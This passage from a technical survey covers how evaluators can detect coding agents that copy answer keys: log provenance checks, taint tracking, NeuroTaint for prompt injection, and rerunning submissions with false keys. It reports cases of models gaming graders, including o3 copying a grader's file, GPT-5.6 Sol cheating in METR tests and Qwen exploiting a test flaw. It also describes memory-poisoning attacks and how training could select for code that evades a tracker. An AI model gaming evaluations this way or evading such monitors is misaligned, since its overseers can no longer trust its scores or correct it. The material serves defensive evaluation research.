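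A grader can prevent step 2 by keeping the hidden tests out of the agent's sandbox and adding them to a fresh container after submission, as in *Zero2Repo* (2026). If the agent could have reached the key, the evaluator has to examine how it produced the program.

### Tracing answer values through the agent's log

Most evaluation systems save a log of the agent's commands, the output of those commands and the text the agent wrote. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* describes a check that searches this log for the origin of each answer. The check first compares the submitted output with the reference answer to find the values that matter, then sorts them into four categories.

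| Category | Where the value appears in the log | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Derived | In the output of a command the agent ran | A script counts the primes and prints 5133 |
| Given | In the prompt or an input the agent read | The task description mentions 5133 |
| Typed | In text the agent wrote by hand | The agent types 5133 into a results file |
| Ungrounded | Nowhere | The results file contains 5133 and the log does not show why |

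The check traces single numbers one at a time, but clears a large table as a whole if executed code produced the file containing it. It also searches the agent's messages for admissions of copying or hard-coding. An admission counts against the agent only if the log also shows no honest origin for the value. Unclear cases go to GPT-5.5, which votes three times and must consider whether the task required a computation. The run counts as clean unless a majority votes to convict. A convicted run is called *gamed*.

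The researchers applied the check to 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that scripts grade.

| Model | Gamed runs, out of 97 | Gamed among assessed passes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 (10.3%) | 1 of 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 (14.4%) | 3 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 (25.8%) | 3 of 16 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 (39.2%) | 6 of 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 (50.5%) | 10 of 21 |

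Gemini's figure is probably too low, because 28 of its runs received no verdict. The researchers reviewed all 63 convictions of Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Sol by hand and upheld every one, so the convictions look reliable by the check's own definition. Under that definition, a run is convicted when there is no computation behind the answer in the log. This doesn't establish an intent to cheat, and the rates don't measure theft of an answer key. Across the five models, 122 of the 136 convictions were for values that matched the reference but appeared in nothing the agent had read or run. Another ten were for copying a value the agent had been given, and four were based on admissions.

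On Terminal-Bench, where many tasks require code, the check classified 4.5% to 12.1% of runs as gaming, depending on the model. The researchers note that these figures include gaming through answer values but not code written only to pass the tests.

The check is also weakest when executed code writes the value. To find out what the check misses, the researchers planted the reference value in runs it had cleared. It flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which nothing in the log accounted for the value, but only 2 of the 45 in which executed code had written it. The researchers acknowledge that a made-up value looks derived if it passes through executed code. The same gap would help the program in the timeline evade the check if the agent tested it once before submitting, because 5133 would then appear in the output of a command.

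The check also assumes that the agent never saw the reference answer. If the agent displays expected.txt with a shell command, the log contains 5133 as command output, and the value might count as derived even though the agent only read it. To adapt the check to stolen answer keys, an evaluator would need a separate category for values that first appear when the agent opens the key.

The paper's overall trust figures cover more than cheating. Only 22.6% of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam and 42.2% of 180 on Terminal-Bench cleared all of the paper's checks. These checks also cover whether regrading reproduces the score, whether the agent reported its result truthfully, and whether repeated runs give similar scores. On Terminal-Bench, unstable scores were the main reason for failure, so the 57.8% that failed at least one check is not a rate of cheating.

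### Why matching by content is weak

A content match depends on how the value is written, whereas a taint label can survive a change of form. A search for "5133" misses "5,133" and the same number in another base, and either change can be made without trying to hide anything. Stinson and Mitchell's bot detector had the same weakness.

Looser matching introduces other errors. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that pattern-based detectors miss content derived from the original, while comparisons of *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, fail on short or restructured outputs. The paper instead proposes giving a separate language model all the relevant protected records and the proposed output, and asking whether the output derives from the records. This suits private data, which an honest output has little reason to resemble, but not the prime-counting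 task, because an honest output there matches the answer key exactly.

### NeuroTaint

In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) combine content matching with a test of influence. Their tool, NeuroTaint, analyses an agent's log after the run. They built it to detect *prompt injection*, in which a web page or email contains instructions meant to take over the agent. The sources are tools that return outside content, and the sinks are tools whose actions have consequences, such as sending email or running code.

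NeuroTaint builds a graph of the agent's tool calls and saves the labels with anything the agent stores, so that they are still available when the agent retrieves the data days later. When the log shows a call to a sink, NeuroTaint looks for the source's content in that call using four tests:

- It adds a unique random string to the source's content and checks whether the string reaches the sink.
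- It measures how much text the source and the sink share.
- It compares their embeddings, which can reveal a paraphrase.
- It splits a long source into chunks and compares each one, in case only a small part was used.

If all four find nothing, NeuroTaint tests for influence. It replaces the source's content in the log with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. This resembles the paired runs used to define noninterference, applied to the agent instead of the program, and it could in principle catch a case like Kimi K3's. But the language model only predicts the second run, and its stated confidence isn't a calibrated probability.

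To evaluate NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues wrote TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, information from the source reaches or influences the sink.

| Kind of scenario | Scenarios | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Directly copied text | 60 | 60 |
| Content found by matching fragments | 15 | 15 |
| Repeated paraphrase | 42 | 35 |
| Content passed between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 |
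| Influence without copied content | 40 | 37 |
| Other flows | 13 | 12 |
| No flow, ordinary case | 180 | 179 |
| No flow, answer available from the model's own knowledge | 6 | 5 |
| No flow, but source and sink on the same topic | 14 | 0 |

Overall, NeuroTaint caught 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.928. FIDES, an earlier system that relies mainly on labels and known paths between tools, scored 0.522.

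In the last row, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and sink merely shared a topic. This is worrying for a grader because a correct program always shares a topic with its reference solution. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the flagged cases, it dismissed all 16 of NeuroTaint's false alarms, though the share of flows caught fell to 89.5%. But Opus's instructions listed topical overlap among the harmless explanations, and it was judging whether an action was unsafe, whereas a grader needs to know whether an answer was copied.

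Some of the settings also make it hard to generalize from the scores. Cai and colleagues normally require an embedding similarity of 0.60, but they used 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If those policies applied to the scenarios without a flow, as their name suggests, NeuroTaint had an advantage that no deployed detector would have. The threshold for shared text, 0.15 of the shorter text's length, is unsuitable for short answers. If NeuroTaint compares characters, a single digit in common with "5133" gives 0.25 and counts as a match.

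### Rewriting that removes labels

NeuroTaint's misses after repeated paraphrase are examples of what Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, call *semantic laundering*. Let T(t) be the set of labels on a text t, and let φ be a rewriting by a language model, such as a summary or translation. Laundering occurs when

T(φ(t)) ⊂ T(t),

so that the new text has fewer labels than the old one although its meaning survives. In their example, "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" becomes "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" and then "Improved login security". A tracker that looks for the secret name Titan loses the label at the first rewriting. Nobody has to intend this, since summarising is ordinary work for a language model. A reference solution could go through the same process if an agent described its method in a note and later wrote new code from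 the note.

To address this, Wu and Gong label each text by its origin and give every rewritten version all the labels of its inputs. They prove that these labels can overestimate what a text depends on but never underestimate it. This follows almost directly from taking the union of the input labels, and it holds only if the tracker records every input.

An agent's long-term memory makes it harder to keep a record of where content came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that tells an agent to resume a certain workflow in future. When a language model condenses the session into a memory, it may record the instruction as the user's own habit. In tests based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, between 95.8% and 100% of the memories from malicious cases misattributed outside content in this way. The prompts for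 writing these memories did not ask the model to track sources, so the rates describe an unprotected system.

The researchers store the source where the model cannot edit it, separately from the text, and give each claim in a memory no more authority than its least trusted source. A grader could apply the same principle to an agent's notes, so that "The count should be 5133" would keep the label KEY however the model worded it.

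Coding agents also shorten their own working history when it grows too long, and *Compaction Laundering* (2026) reports that this can destroy the record of where text came from. Inspecting the shortened text does not reliably make up for the lost record. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which summaries of toxic conversations passed a toxicity classifier but still made later agents' replies more toxic than neutral summaries did.

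### Labelling everything the model writes afterwards

The safe response is to assume that a model uses everything it has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label propagation through language models as an open problem, which for now leaves no choice but to give the output all the labels of the input. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a *floating label* that accumulates the labels of all data observed so far. If F is the floating label, then at step t

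F(t) = F(t − 1) ∪ labels(input at step t),

and everything the model writes at that step receives F(t). Under a similar rule in *SPA* (2026), an attacker cannot use a model to turn untrusted text into trusted text, because the output inherits the restrictions on the input. In *SafeFlow* (2026), labels last until an explicit release rule removes them, and no explanation written by the model can do so.

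A union never removes a label, so after one marked read, every later output carries KEY, whether or not the model used what it read. The share of the whole run that this affects depends on how early the read happens. If an agent takes m steps and b of them, at random positions, read marked data, the expected share of labelled steps is

((m + 1) / m) × (b / (b + 1)).

| Marked reads in a 20-step run | Expected share of steps labelled |
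|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 70.0% |
| 4 | 84.0% |
| 10 | 95.5% |

Security researchers call this *label creep*. It is the same problem as giving a whole process a single label, except that here the label applies to the agent. If the evaluator carries KEY over into the submitted file, the constant 5133 has a label in step 5 of the timeline and the tracker raises an alarm. But the harmless limit of 50,000 also gets the KEY label, as does every other constant the agent wrote after the read. Tracking the program then adds no information beyond the log entry for the read.

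Like process labels, the rule still works for a hidden answer key that honest runs never need to open. It fails when agents may read tests that contain expected outputs, because nearly every submission would then carry KEY.

Splitting work among several agents can slow the spread of sensitive labels, since each agent has its own floating label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this without running any language models in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). They divided tasks of 20 tool calls among agents connected in different ways and counted the calls that introduced or carried a sensitive label. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central hub labelled about 5 percentage points more calls than letting agents communicate directly. Adding agents reduced the spread further, but in densely connected systems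 the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Even the ideal layout left some label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a safe way to remove labels.

Labelling a model's output more precisely requires evidence about which inputs the model used. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, studied calls to language models from programs in 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs did not affect the output. Labelling the output with every input is therefore right about most inputs to a single call, but the false labels build up over many calls, a problem called label creep. Their tool, Sightline, examines the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of a text draws on earlier parts. A model can attend to an input without using it, so Sightline is trained on labelled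 examples to recognise which patterns indicate use. With its threshold set to miss about 1% of true flows, it removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the false ones, and in one agent it removed about half of the label creep.

For an answer key, even a 1% miss rate may be too high. If the key could reach the submission only through 20 successive calls, and misses were independent, KEY would survive all of them with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The 1% is also an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones the researchers used for calibration.

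## Whether training against a grader could teach a model to launder data

If a grader gives no marks to submissions that set off the tracker, code that copies the answer key and loses the label scores higher than code that copies the key and keeps the label. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The tracker's gaps could therefore affect what the model learns to write, even if the model has no information about the tracker.

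There is good evidence that models exploit graders, and fairly good evidence that training can make this more common. One useful experiment tests the effect of a detector's penalty. There is almost no evidence on whether a model would learn to write code that loses taint labels.

### How often models exploit graders

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution, but the environment also offered shortcuts. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

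About a quarter of the exploits were leaks, in which the agent took answers from information stored beside the task. In one run, o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. It instead found a file that belonged to the grader and copied the identifiers from it, using two tool calls. A taint tracker could label a file like that, but it would not help detect the most common exploit, skipping or faking an intermediate step, because that copies nothing from an answer key.

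These models date from 2024 and 2025. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated a newer one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating.

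| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, which is the kind of copying a tracker is meant to catch. METR also believes prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the result can't be attributed to training alone.

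### Whether training makes it more common

Thaman compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on worked examples. R1-Zero exploited the tasks in 13.9% of cases and V3 in 0.6%. The gap is much too large to be chance, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models' entire later training differed.

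Thaman also reports a gap in each of the four task families, but those figures need more caution. Each model attempted ten instances per family, with six steps in each, so a single exploit would give a rate above 1%. Yet V3's reported family rates are between 0.4% and 0.8%.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open-weight models from before and after training that included reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later model exploited its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a complicated task to cheat.

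In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of one model that differed only in how they were graded. The model had to find a rule that explained which trains in a puzzle were eastbound, such as "trains that carry a red car". One grader checked only whether the answer classified each train correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains would pass. The other tested the answer on the same puzzle with the trains renamed, where a real rule still works but a list fails. For the copy trained with the weaker grader, a gap between its scores on the two graders opened partway through training and kept widening, while for the other copy the gap stayed near zero.

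For training against a grader to produce cheating, a model may also need some prior tendency to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning amplified cheating tendencies a model had picked up during earlier fine-tuning.

Training against a flawed grader does not always make a model exploit it more. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on short Python problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. Over 400 training steps, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed flat for two of the models and fell for the third. It did not grow in a run twice as long either. The models had already produced the same wrong outputs before this training, so Zhang concludes that the tests were probably rewarding existing mistakes rather than teaching the models to exploit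 the tests.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that some cheats work on more problems than others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that also accepted one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training lowered this to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, and raised it to 16% when the same one worked on all 64. With a larger learning rate, the shared wrong answer gained about 60 percentage points.

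The pattern arises because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Rewarding an answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the pattern disappeared. They hypothesize that the same thing happens in larger models but have not tested this. If they are right, a gap in a taint tracker is the more worrying kind of flaw, because the tracker applies the same propagation rules to every task.

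### What a detector's penalty changes

The closest thing to an experiment with a tracker is *Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025), which trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 992 programming problems. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and a flaw in the grader let the model's answer replace that function with its own version. Before training, Qwen exploited the flaw, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. In every unprotected run, the model discovered the flaw within roughly 80 to 100 steps. The trained models exploited it in about 79% of their answers, compared with about 0% for models trained without the flaw.

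The researchers then added monitors. A *penalty* subtracts reward from an answer that the monitor flags, while a *filter* drops the flagged answer so that it has no direct influence on training. They tried each method with several monitors, using three training runs for each combination:

- a check against the real tests, which identified every exploit;
- the same check with some verdicts reversed, to bring its accuracy down to 90% or 70%;
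- a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations;
- Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged the written code.

With the perfect check, exploitation ended at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under the filter. The probe was only 80% accurate during training, but its penalty still prevented exploitation in all three runs, whereas one of the three filtered runs learned the exploit. The Haiku judge caught 85% to 95% of the exploits but was right only about half the time. Its penalty still gave some protection but clearly reduced coding ability, while two of its three filtered runs learned the exploit. Penalties did better overall, though three runs are too few for a precise comparison.

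One penalised run failed for a reason that matters for taint tracking. A correct answer earned 3 points and proper formatting another 0.5, so a successful exploit was worth 3.5. If the monitor catches a share r of exploits and subtracts a penalty P from each, an exploit earns on average

3.5 − rP.

A wrong but honest answer scores 0.5, so exploiting the grader scores higher on average than failing honestly unless the penalty P is greater than 3/r, where r is the share of exploits the monitor catches. With r at 90% and P at 3, the average exploit scored 0.8. Raising the penalty to 4 would have lowered that to −0.1. If the monitor caught only 10% of exploits, the penalty would have to exceed 30, and if it caught none, no penalty would be large enough.

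The 90% monitor missed exploits because the researchers had reversed some of its verdicts, regardless of how the code was written. A taint tracker's misses do depend on the code. It may catch nearly all plain copying but miss every copy that passes through an operation with no propagation rule. Training can then favour that kind of copying, because it goes unpunished even when the tracker's average detection rate is high.

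There were hints of something similar with Qwen. In runs where exploitation broke out, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. The judge was worse at assessing long answers, and in one run the answers grew unusually long. The researchers say there were too few such runs to show that the model was learning to evade the monitor. They also cite earlier work in which models learned to evade other kinds of monitor when trained against them.

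METR also writes that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

### Accidental and deliberate label loss

No published experiment appears to have trained a model against a taint tracker or measured whether such training makes code that loses labels more common. *HACKTRACE*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), comes fairly close in purpose. It detects reward hacking from a coding model's internal states and from features of the finished files, and the researchers suggest using its signal during reinforcement learning. But it does not track labels, so its results do not show what a taint tracker would miss.

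Even without training against a tracker, a model will probably write some code that loses labels, because ordinary string splitting and number parsing can lose them. If the model sometimes copies an answer key, some of those copies will probably lose the label by accident, because of how the model usually handles text and files.

Label loss is deliberate if the model writes code that loses the label in order to escape the tracker. Training can also make such code more common because it escapes the tracker, even if the model doesn't plan it. Training has then selected for laundering, although each program may be identical to one that lost the label by accident.

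The text of a single program is therefore weak evidence of which of these happened. Helff and colleagues faced the same difficulty when GPT-5 wrote a list of trains in the form of a logical rule. They suggest that training may have favoured concealment, but the task asked for a rule, so the model might have used that form only to follow the instructions.

A better test would be to train two copies of a model with the same grader, count the tracker's verdict towards the reward in only one run, and compare how common such code becomes. If label-losing programs became a larger share of all copying only in that run, selection would be the likely cause. Samples from before training would show how much label loss was accidental, much as Zhang's did for wrong programs. The evaluator would need to identify copying without relying on labels, for example by changing the key and checking whether the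 output changes. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as reasoning in which the model discusses avoiding the tracker.

### How selection could work without intent

A toy calculation shows how selection could spread code that is very rare at first. Suppose 90% of submissions are honest, 9.9% copy the answer key in a way the tracker can follow, and 0.1% copy it in a way that loses the taint label. Honest submissions score 0.3 on average because the tasks are hard. Submissions with trackable copying score 0.05 because the tracker nearly always catches them, and those that lose the label score 0.95.

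In each round, the share of each kind is multiplied by its expected reward, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%:

new share = old share × reward / average reward.

| Rounds completed | Honest work | Plain copying | Label-losing copying | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 89.9% | under 0.01% | 10.0% | 0.37 |
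| 5 | 73.9% | under 0.01% | 26.1% | 0.47 |
| 6 | 47.2% | under 0.01% | 52.8% | 0.64 |

After two rounds, copying of both kinds has fallen from 10% to 1.4% of submissions, so the tracker seems to be a success. Copying then grows to more than half of submissions, and label-losing copying overtakes honest work in the sixth round. During this growth, alarms stay close to zero and the average reward keeps rising, as it would if the model were improving.

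Without the tracker, plain copying would also earn 0.95 and overtake honest work in two rounds. Label-losing copying would still make up only 1% of all copying, because both kinds would grow at the same rate. In this example, the tracker delays the takeover by four rounds but causes label-losing copying to take over instead of plain copying.

An evaluator who watched only rewards and alarms could not tell the later rounds from real progress. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related result about graders that accept wrong answers. The complete record of training would look the same if those answers were right, so no monitor that uses only the record can reliably tell that they are wrong. Somebody has to add information about correctness, for example by auditing a sample of accepted answers. The proof does not directly cover copied answers, because they may be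 correct, but an evaluator similarly needs information from a source other than the grader or the tracker.

The number of rounds depends on the starting shares and the rewards. If honest work starts with share h and reward H, and label-losing copying with share s and a larger reward R, the copying overtakes once the number of rounds exceeds

ln(h / s) / ln(R / H).

| Change to the example | Rounds until label-losing copying overtakes honest work |
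|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| It starts at 5% of submissions, with honest work still at 90% | 3 |
| It starts at one submission in a million | 12 |
| Honest work earns 0.8 | 40 |
| Honest work earns 0.95 or more | never |
| No submission does it at the start | never |

The share of copying that escapes detection at the start of training depends partly on the tracker. If the tracker loses labels whenever a program splits a string, much of the copying may escape from the start, and the model has very little to learn. Fixing the gaps in common operations first therefore slows selection the most.

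### What the toy calculation omits

The calculation shows only that selection needs no intent. It cannot predict what will happen in a real training run, because it leaves out several things:

- **Chance.** Real training scores a limited sample of answers. In a batch of 256, as used with Qwen, a behaviour with a share of 0.1% would appear about once in four steps, and it might disappear before training reinforced it.
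- **The size of each update.** Training adjusts a model's parameters gradually and does not multiply shares by rewards. Qwen began exploiting its grader at nearly the same rate as the toy's label-losing code, and the exploit took 80 to 100 steps to take over, so six rounds should not be read as six training steps.
- **Similar behaviours.** Both kinds of copying begin by opening the answer key. A penalty for plain copying might therefore discourage the other kind too. The probe's penalty for Qwen kept failed attempts rare as well as successful exploits, which suggests that penalties can spread in this way.
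- **Differences between tasks.** The key may be readable in some tasks and not in others. By the account of Li and colleagues, the tasks where copying fails would then push it down everywhere.
- **Changing rewards.** The model gets better at honest work as it trains, and the evaluator may find the gap and close it.
- **New behaviours.** The toy has three fixed kinds of submission, whereas a real model can combine old habits or come across something new.

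### Why a model might never learn it

A model may learn easier cheats before it learns to launder data. An agent that can open the answer key while it works can type the answer into its program without laundering it. Qwen did not need an answer key, because replacing the test function earned full marks. Once a cheat like that earns nearly the maximum reward, a more complicated one can add little. The risk of laundering is therefore highest where an evaluator has blocked the easier cheats but the running program can still read the key.

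The model may also never discover laundering during training. Training can reinforce only what the model writes, and Zhang's models did not move towards the wrong programs their tests would have accepted, even though some of those programs were already appearing. The techniques that malware researchers used against TaintDroid, such as passing data through timing or screen images, would be very unlikely to appear in ordinary solutions. But an ordinary solution could easily split a string or parse a number, so this argument is weak for a tracker that mishandles those operations.

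Finally, models may have less reason to cheat on a given task as they improve, because they find it easier to solve honestly. Thaman found that exploit rates rose when tasks got harder, even though the shortcuts stayed the same. The median honest solution needed 12 tool calls in the standard tasks and 23 in the hard ones, and R1-Zero's exploit rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. But developers tend to move on to harder tasks as their models improve, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is much more capable than the models in Thaman's study, still cheated often in METR's tests.

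The evidence makes it plausible that training would favour ordinary code that happens to lose labels, if the key is readable and the tracker's verdict affects the reward. It gives much less reason to expect a model to develop elaborate laundering techniques.

An evaluator can keep the tracker from contributing to this by leaving its verdict out of the reward. In the toy calculation, 99% of copying would then remain visible to the tracker, although copying would spread faster. After an alarm, the evaluator would have to stop the run, make the key unreadable and start again from an earlier version of the model. METR counted a similar choice in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI had not trained against the model's written reasoning, and this restraint reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

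## Checks that do not depend on labels

An evaluator who relies only on a taint tracker has to keep finding and closing gaps in the tracker's propagation rules. Two other defences work whatever route the data takes through a program. The evaluator can rerun the submission with a false answer key and see whether the output changes, or keep the key where the submission cannot read it.

### Running the program with a false key

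Suppose a submission has passed the prime-counting task by printing 5,133. To find out whether it used the stored answer, the evaluator can take these steps:

1. Set up a fresh sandbox with the same task input, a limit of 50,000.
2. Replace 5,133 with a false answer, such as 5,147, in expected.txt and everywhere else the program might find it.
3. Run the program with the same random seed, clock readings and other settings as before.
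4. Save the output before the grader compares it with either key.
5. Run the program once more with the true key. If this output differs from the first one, something other than the key is changing the result, and the evaluator has to fix that before drawing any conclusion.

| Program | Output with 5133 as the key | Output with 5147 as the key |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the primes | 5133 | 5133 |
| Copies the file | 5133 | 5147 |
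| Rebuilds the stored number through branches, losing the label | 5133 | 5147 |
| Counts the primes, but opens the file if that takes over a minute | 5133 | 5133 on a fast machine |

The test is unreliable if any copy of the answer key is left unchanged. The program that o3 wrote for METR took its answer from the scorer's memory, so if only the files had been changed, it would still have returned the true answer and the test would have missed the cheating.

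The false answer also has to be plausible. If the evaluator replaced 5133 with "xxxx", a copying program might crash while converting the text to a number. Or it might reject the text and count the primes itself, and its output would then match an honest program's. Plausible false numbers are easy to invent, but plausible false bug fixes for a large project are much harder, so the method works better for stored values than for reference solutions.

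### How strong the evidence is

The output of a copying program follows the key, which is much stronger evidence than a mere change. Suppose a task has k tests, each with an answer between 0000 and 9999, and the evaluator draws a false answer for each test at random from the 9,999 wrong ones. An honest program never matches the false answer on a test it gets right. On a test it gets wrong, it matches with a probability of at most 1 in 9,999. The chance that it matches all k false answers is therefore at most

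(1/9,999)ᵏ ≈ 10⁻⁴ᵏ.

The chance is one in 10,000 for one test and one in 100 million for two. If only 100 false answers are plausible for each test, the chance for k tests is about 10⁻²ᵏ, and the evaluator needs twice as many tests for the same confidence.

With yes-or-no answers, a match is weak evidence because an honest mistake will also match the only false answer. The evaluator should instead compare the two runs. When the key changes from yes to no, a copied answer changes with it, while an honest mistake stays the same.

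If two runs differ only in the key and produce different outputs, the output depends on the key, which violates noninterference. This does not prove intent, or even that the program copied the answer.

### Why agreement proves little

Two matching outputs are much weaker evidence. *TightLip* (Yumerefendi, Mickle and Cox, 2007) gives the example of a program that reveals only whether a secret number is odd or even. This program would give the same output for 5,133 and 5,147, since both are odd, while still leaking one bit of the secret.

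Further false keys make such a miss less likely. If a share q of the possible false keys would change the output, then m keys drawn independently at random all fail to change it with probability

(1 − q)ᵐ.

| What the output reveals about the stored 5133 | Share of false keys that change the output | False keys needed for a 95% chance of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The whole number | 100% | 1 |
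| Whether it is odd | 50% | 5 |
| Whether its last digit is 7 | 10% | 29 |
| Whether its last two digits are 77 | 1% | 299 |

The leaks that are hardest to find also reveal the least about a four-digit answer. For a yes-or-no answer, a single false key covers every possibility, because there is only one wrong answer.

Without a fixed seed, an honest program that uses random numbers may print something different on each run and be mistaken for one that copies the key. If the seed is fixed, the test covers only that seed and can miss a program that copies the key in one run out of ten. A program may also use the key only for difficult inputs or, like the last one in the first table, only when it is running out of time. The evaluator should therefore reproduce the conditions of the graded run as closely as possible, so that matching outputs are at least evidence about the score in question.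 Even then, a program with a hard-coded answer will pass with any false key, because it never reads the key.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to models in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. They hid the correct answers to maths and coding problems in the prompts, disguising the maths answers as problem IDs. They counted a response as reward hacking if the model was right when given the true answer as a hint but wrong when given a false one.

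On the coding problems, a language model that checked the written reasoning for hacking had an F1 score of only about 10% against these labels. Changing the hint can therefore reveal a dependence that is missing from the model's explanation. The labels are imperfect, because a false hint might mislead a model that could have solved the problem unaided. The method also works only when there is a hint to change. For multiple-choice logic questions, where models could score by guessing, Wang and colleagues had to use GPT-5 as a judge instead.

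### TightLip

Yumerefendi and colleagues built TightLip to stop people from sharing private files by accident, for example by exposing their email on a file-sharing network. When a program tries to read a file marked as sensitive, the operating system makes a copy of the running program, called a *doppelganger*. The original receives the real data, and the copy receives a harmless version in the same format.

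TightLip runs the program and a copy of it side by side while the operating system compares the system calls they make. If both try to send the same data over the network, TightLip allows it. If the data differs, TightLip can block the transmission, stop the program, or let the copy take over, since the copy has never seen the private data.

For the comparison to work, only the private data can differ. TightLip therefore gives both programs the same network data and clock readings, and tries to deliver interruptions to them at the same point. But if the original's running time depends on the secret, the clock readings that the copy receives depend on it too. Both programs could then compute the same secret-dependent output, and TightLip would miss the leak. Yumerefendi and colleagues leave such covert channels out of scope. A grader could avoid this particular problem by using an artificial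 clock whose readings do not depend on how long either run takes.

TightLip added less than 5% to transfer times in most tests and never more than 30%. By comparison, Yumerefendi and colleagues cite slowdowns of about 15-fold and 25-fold, depending on file size, for a web server under TaintCheck. But they tested TightLip on servers that mostly copied files without interpreting them, and the network or disk took up much of the time. If the false data sends the copy down a different branch, the two programs may stop making comparable requests. TightLip then has to treat everything the original writes as sensitive, which causes false alarms.

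### Secure multi-execution

Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010), use repeated runs to prevent leaks instead of detecting them. Their method runs a program once for each level of secrecy. With two levels, the public run receives a default value in place of every secret, and only that run may produce public output. The secret run receives the real data but can write only to secret outputs.

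Devriese and Piessens proved, for a small deterministic language, that every program run this way satisfies noninterference, even if an observer can measure its timing. They also proved that a program which already satisfied a strict form of noninterference behaves as it would in an ordinary run, provided that run finishes. These results do not contradict Russo and Sabelfeld's impossibility theorem, which concerns monitors that watch a single run.

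*Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) reports that all known methods of enforcing noninterference without false alarms depend on multiple executions. These methods change a leaking program's output without reporting the leak, because detecting violations precisely is impossible. Devriese and Piessens suggest that a system could warn the user when the run with access to secrets would have sent different public data. An evaluator makes much the same comparison when running a submission with a false key.

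When secure multi-execution is used for grading, the submission's answer is the public output, which only the public run may produce. The grader doesn't need the secret run, so the method reduces to running the submission once without the answer key.

### Dual execution

*LDX* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2016) changes the secret in a second run and compares the two runs' outputs at the sink. It addresses the problem of runs that take different branches. In one example, a program calculates an employee's pay rise and sends it to another computer. The second run changes the secret job title from staff to manager, so the program reads different files and uses a different calculation before sending the result.

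LDX tracks each run's progress by counting its requests to the operating system. If one branch makes fewer requests than another, LDX adds the difference to the count when the branches rejoin. Both runs therefore reach the final transmission with the same count, so LDX can compare what they send.

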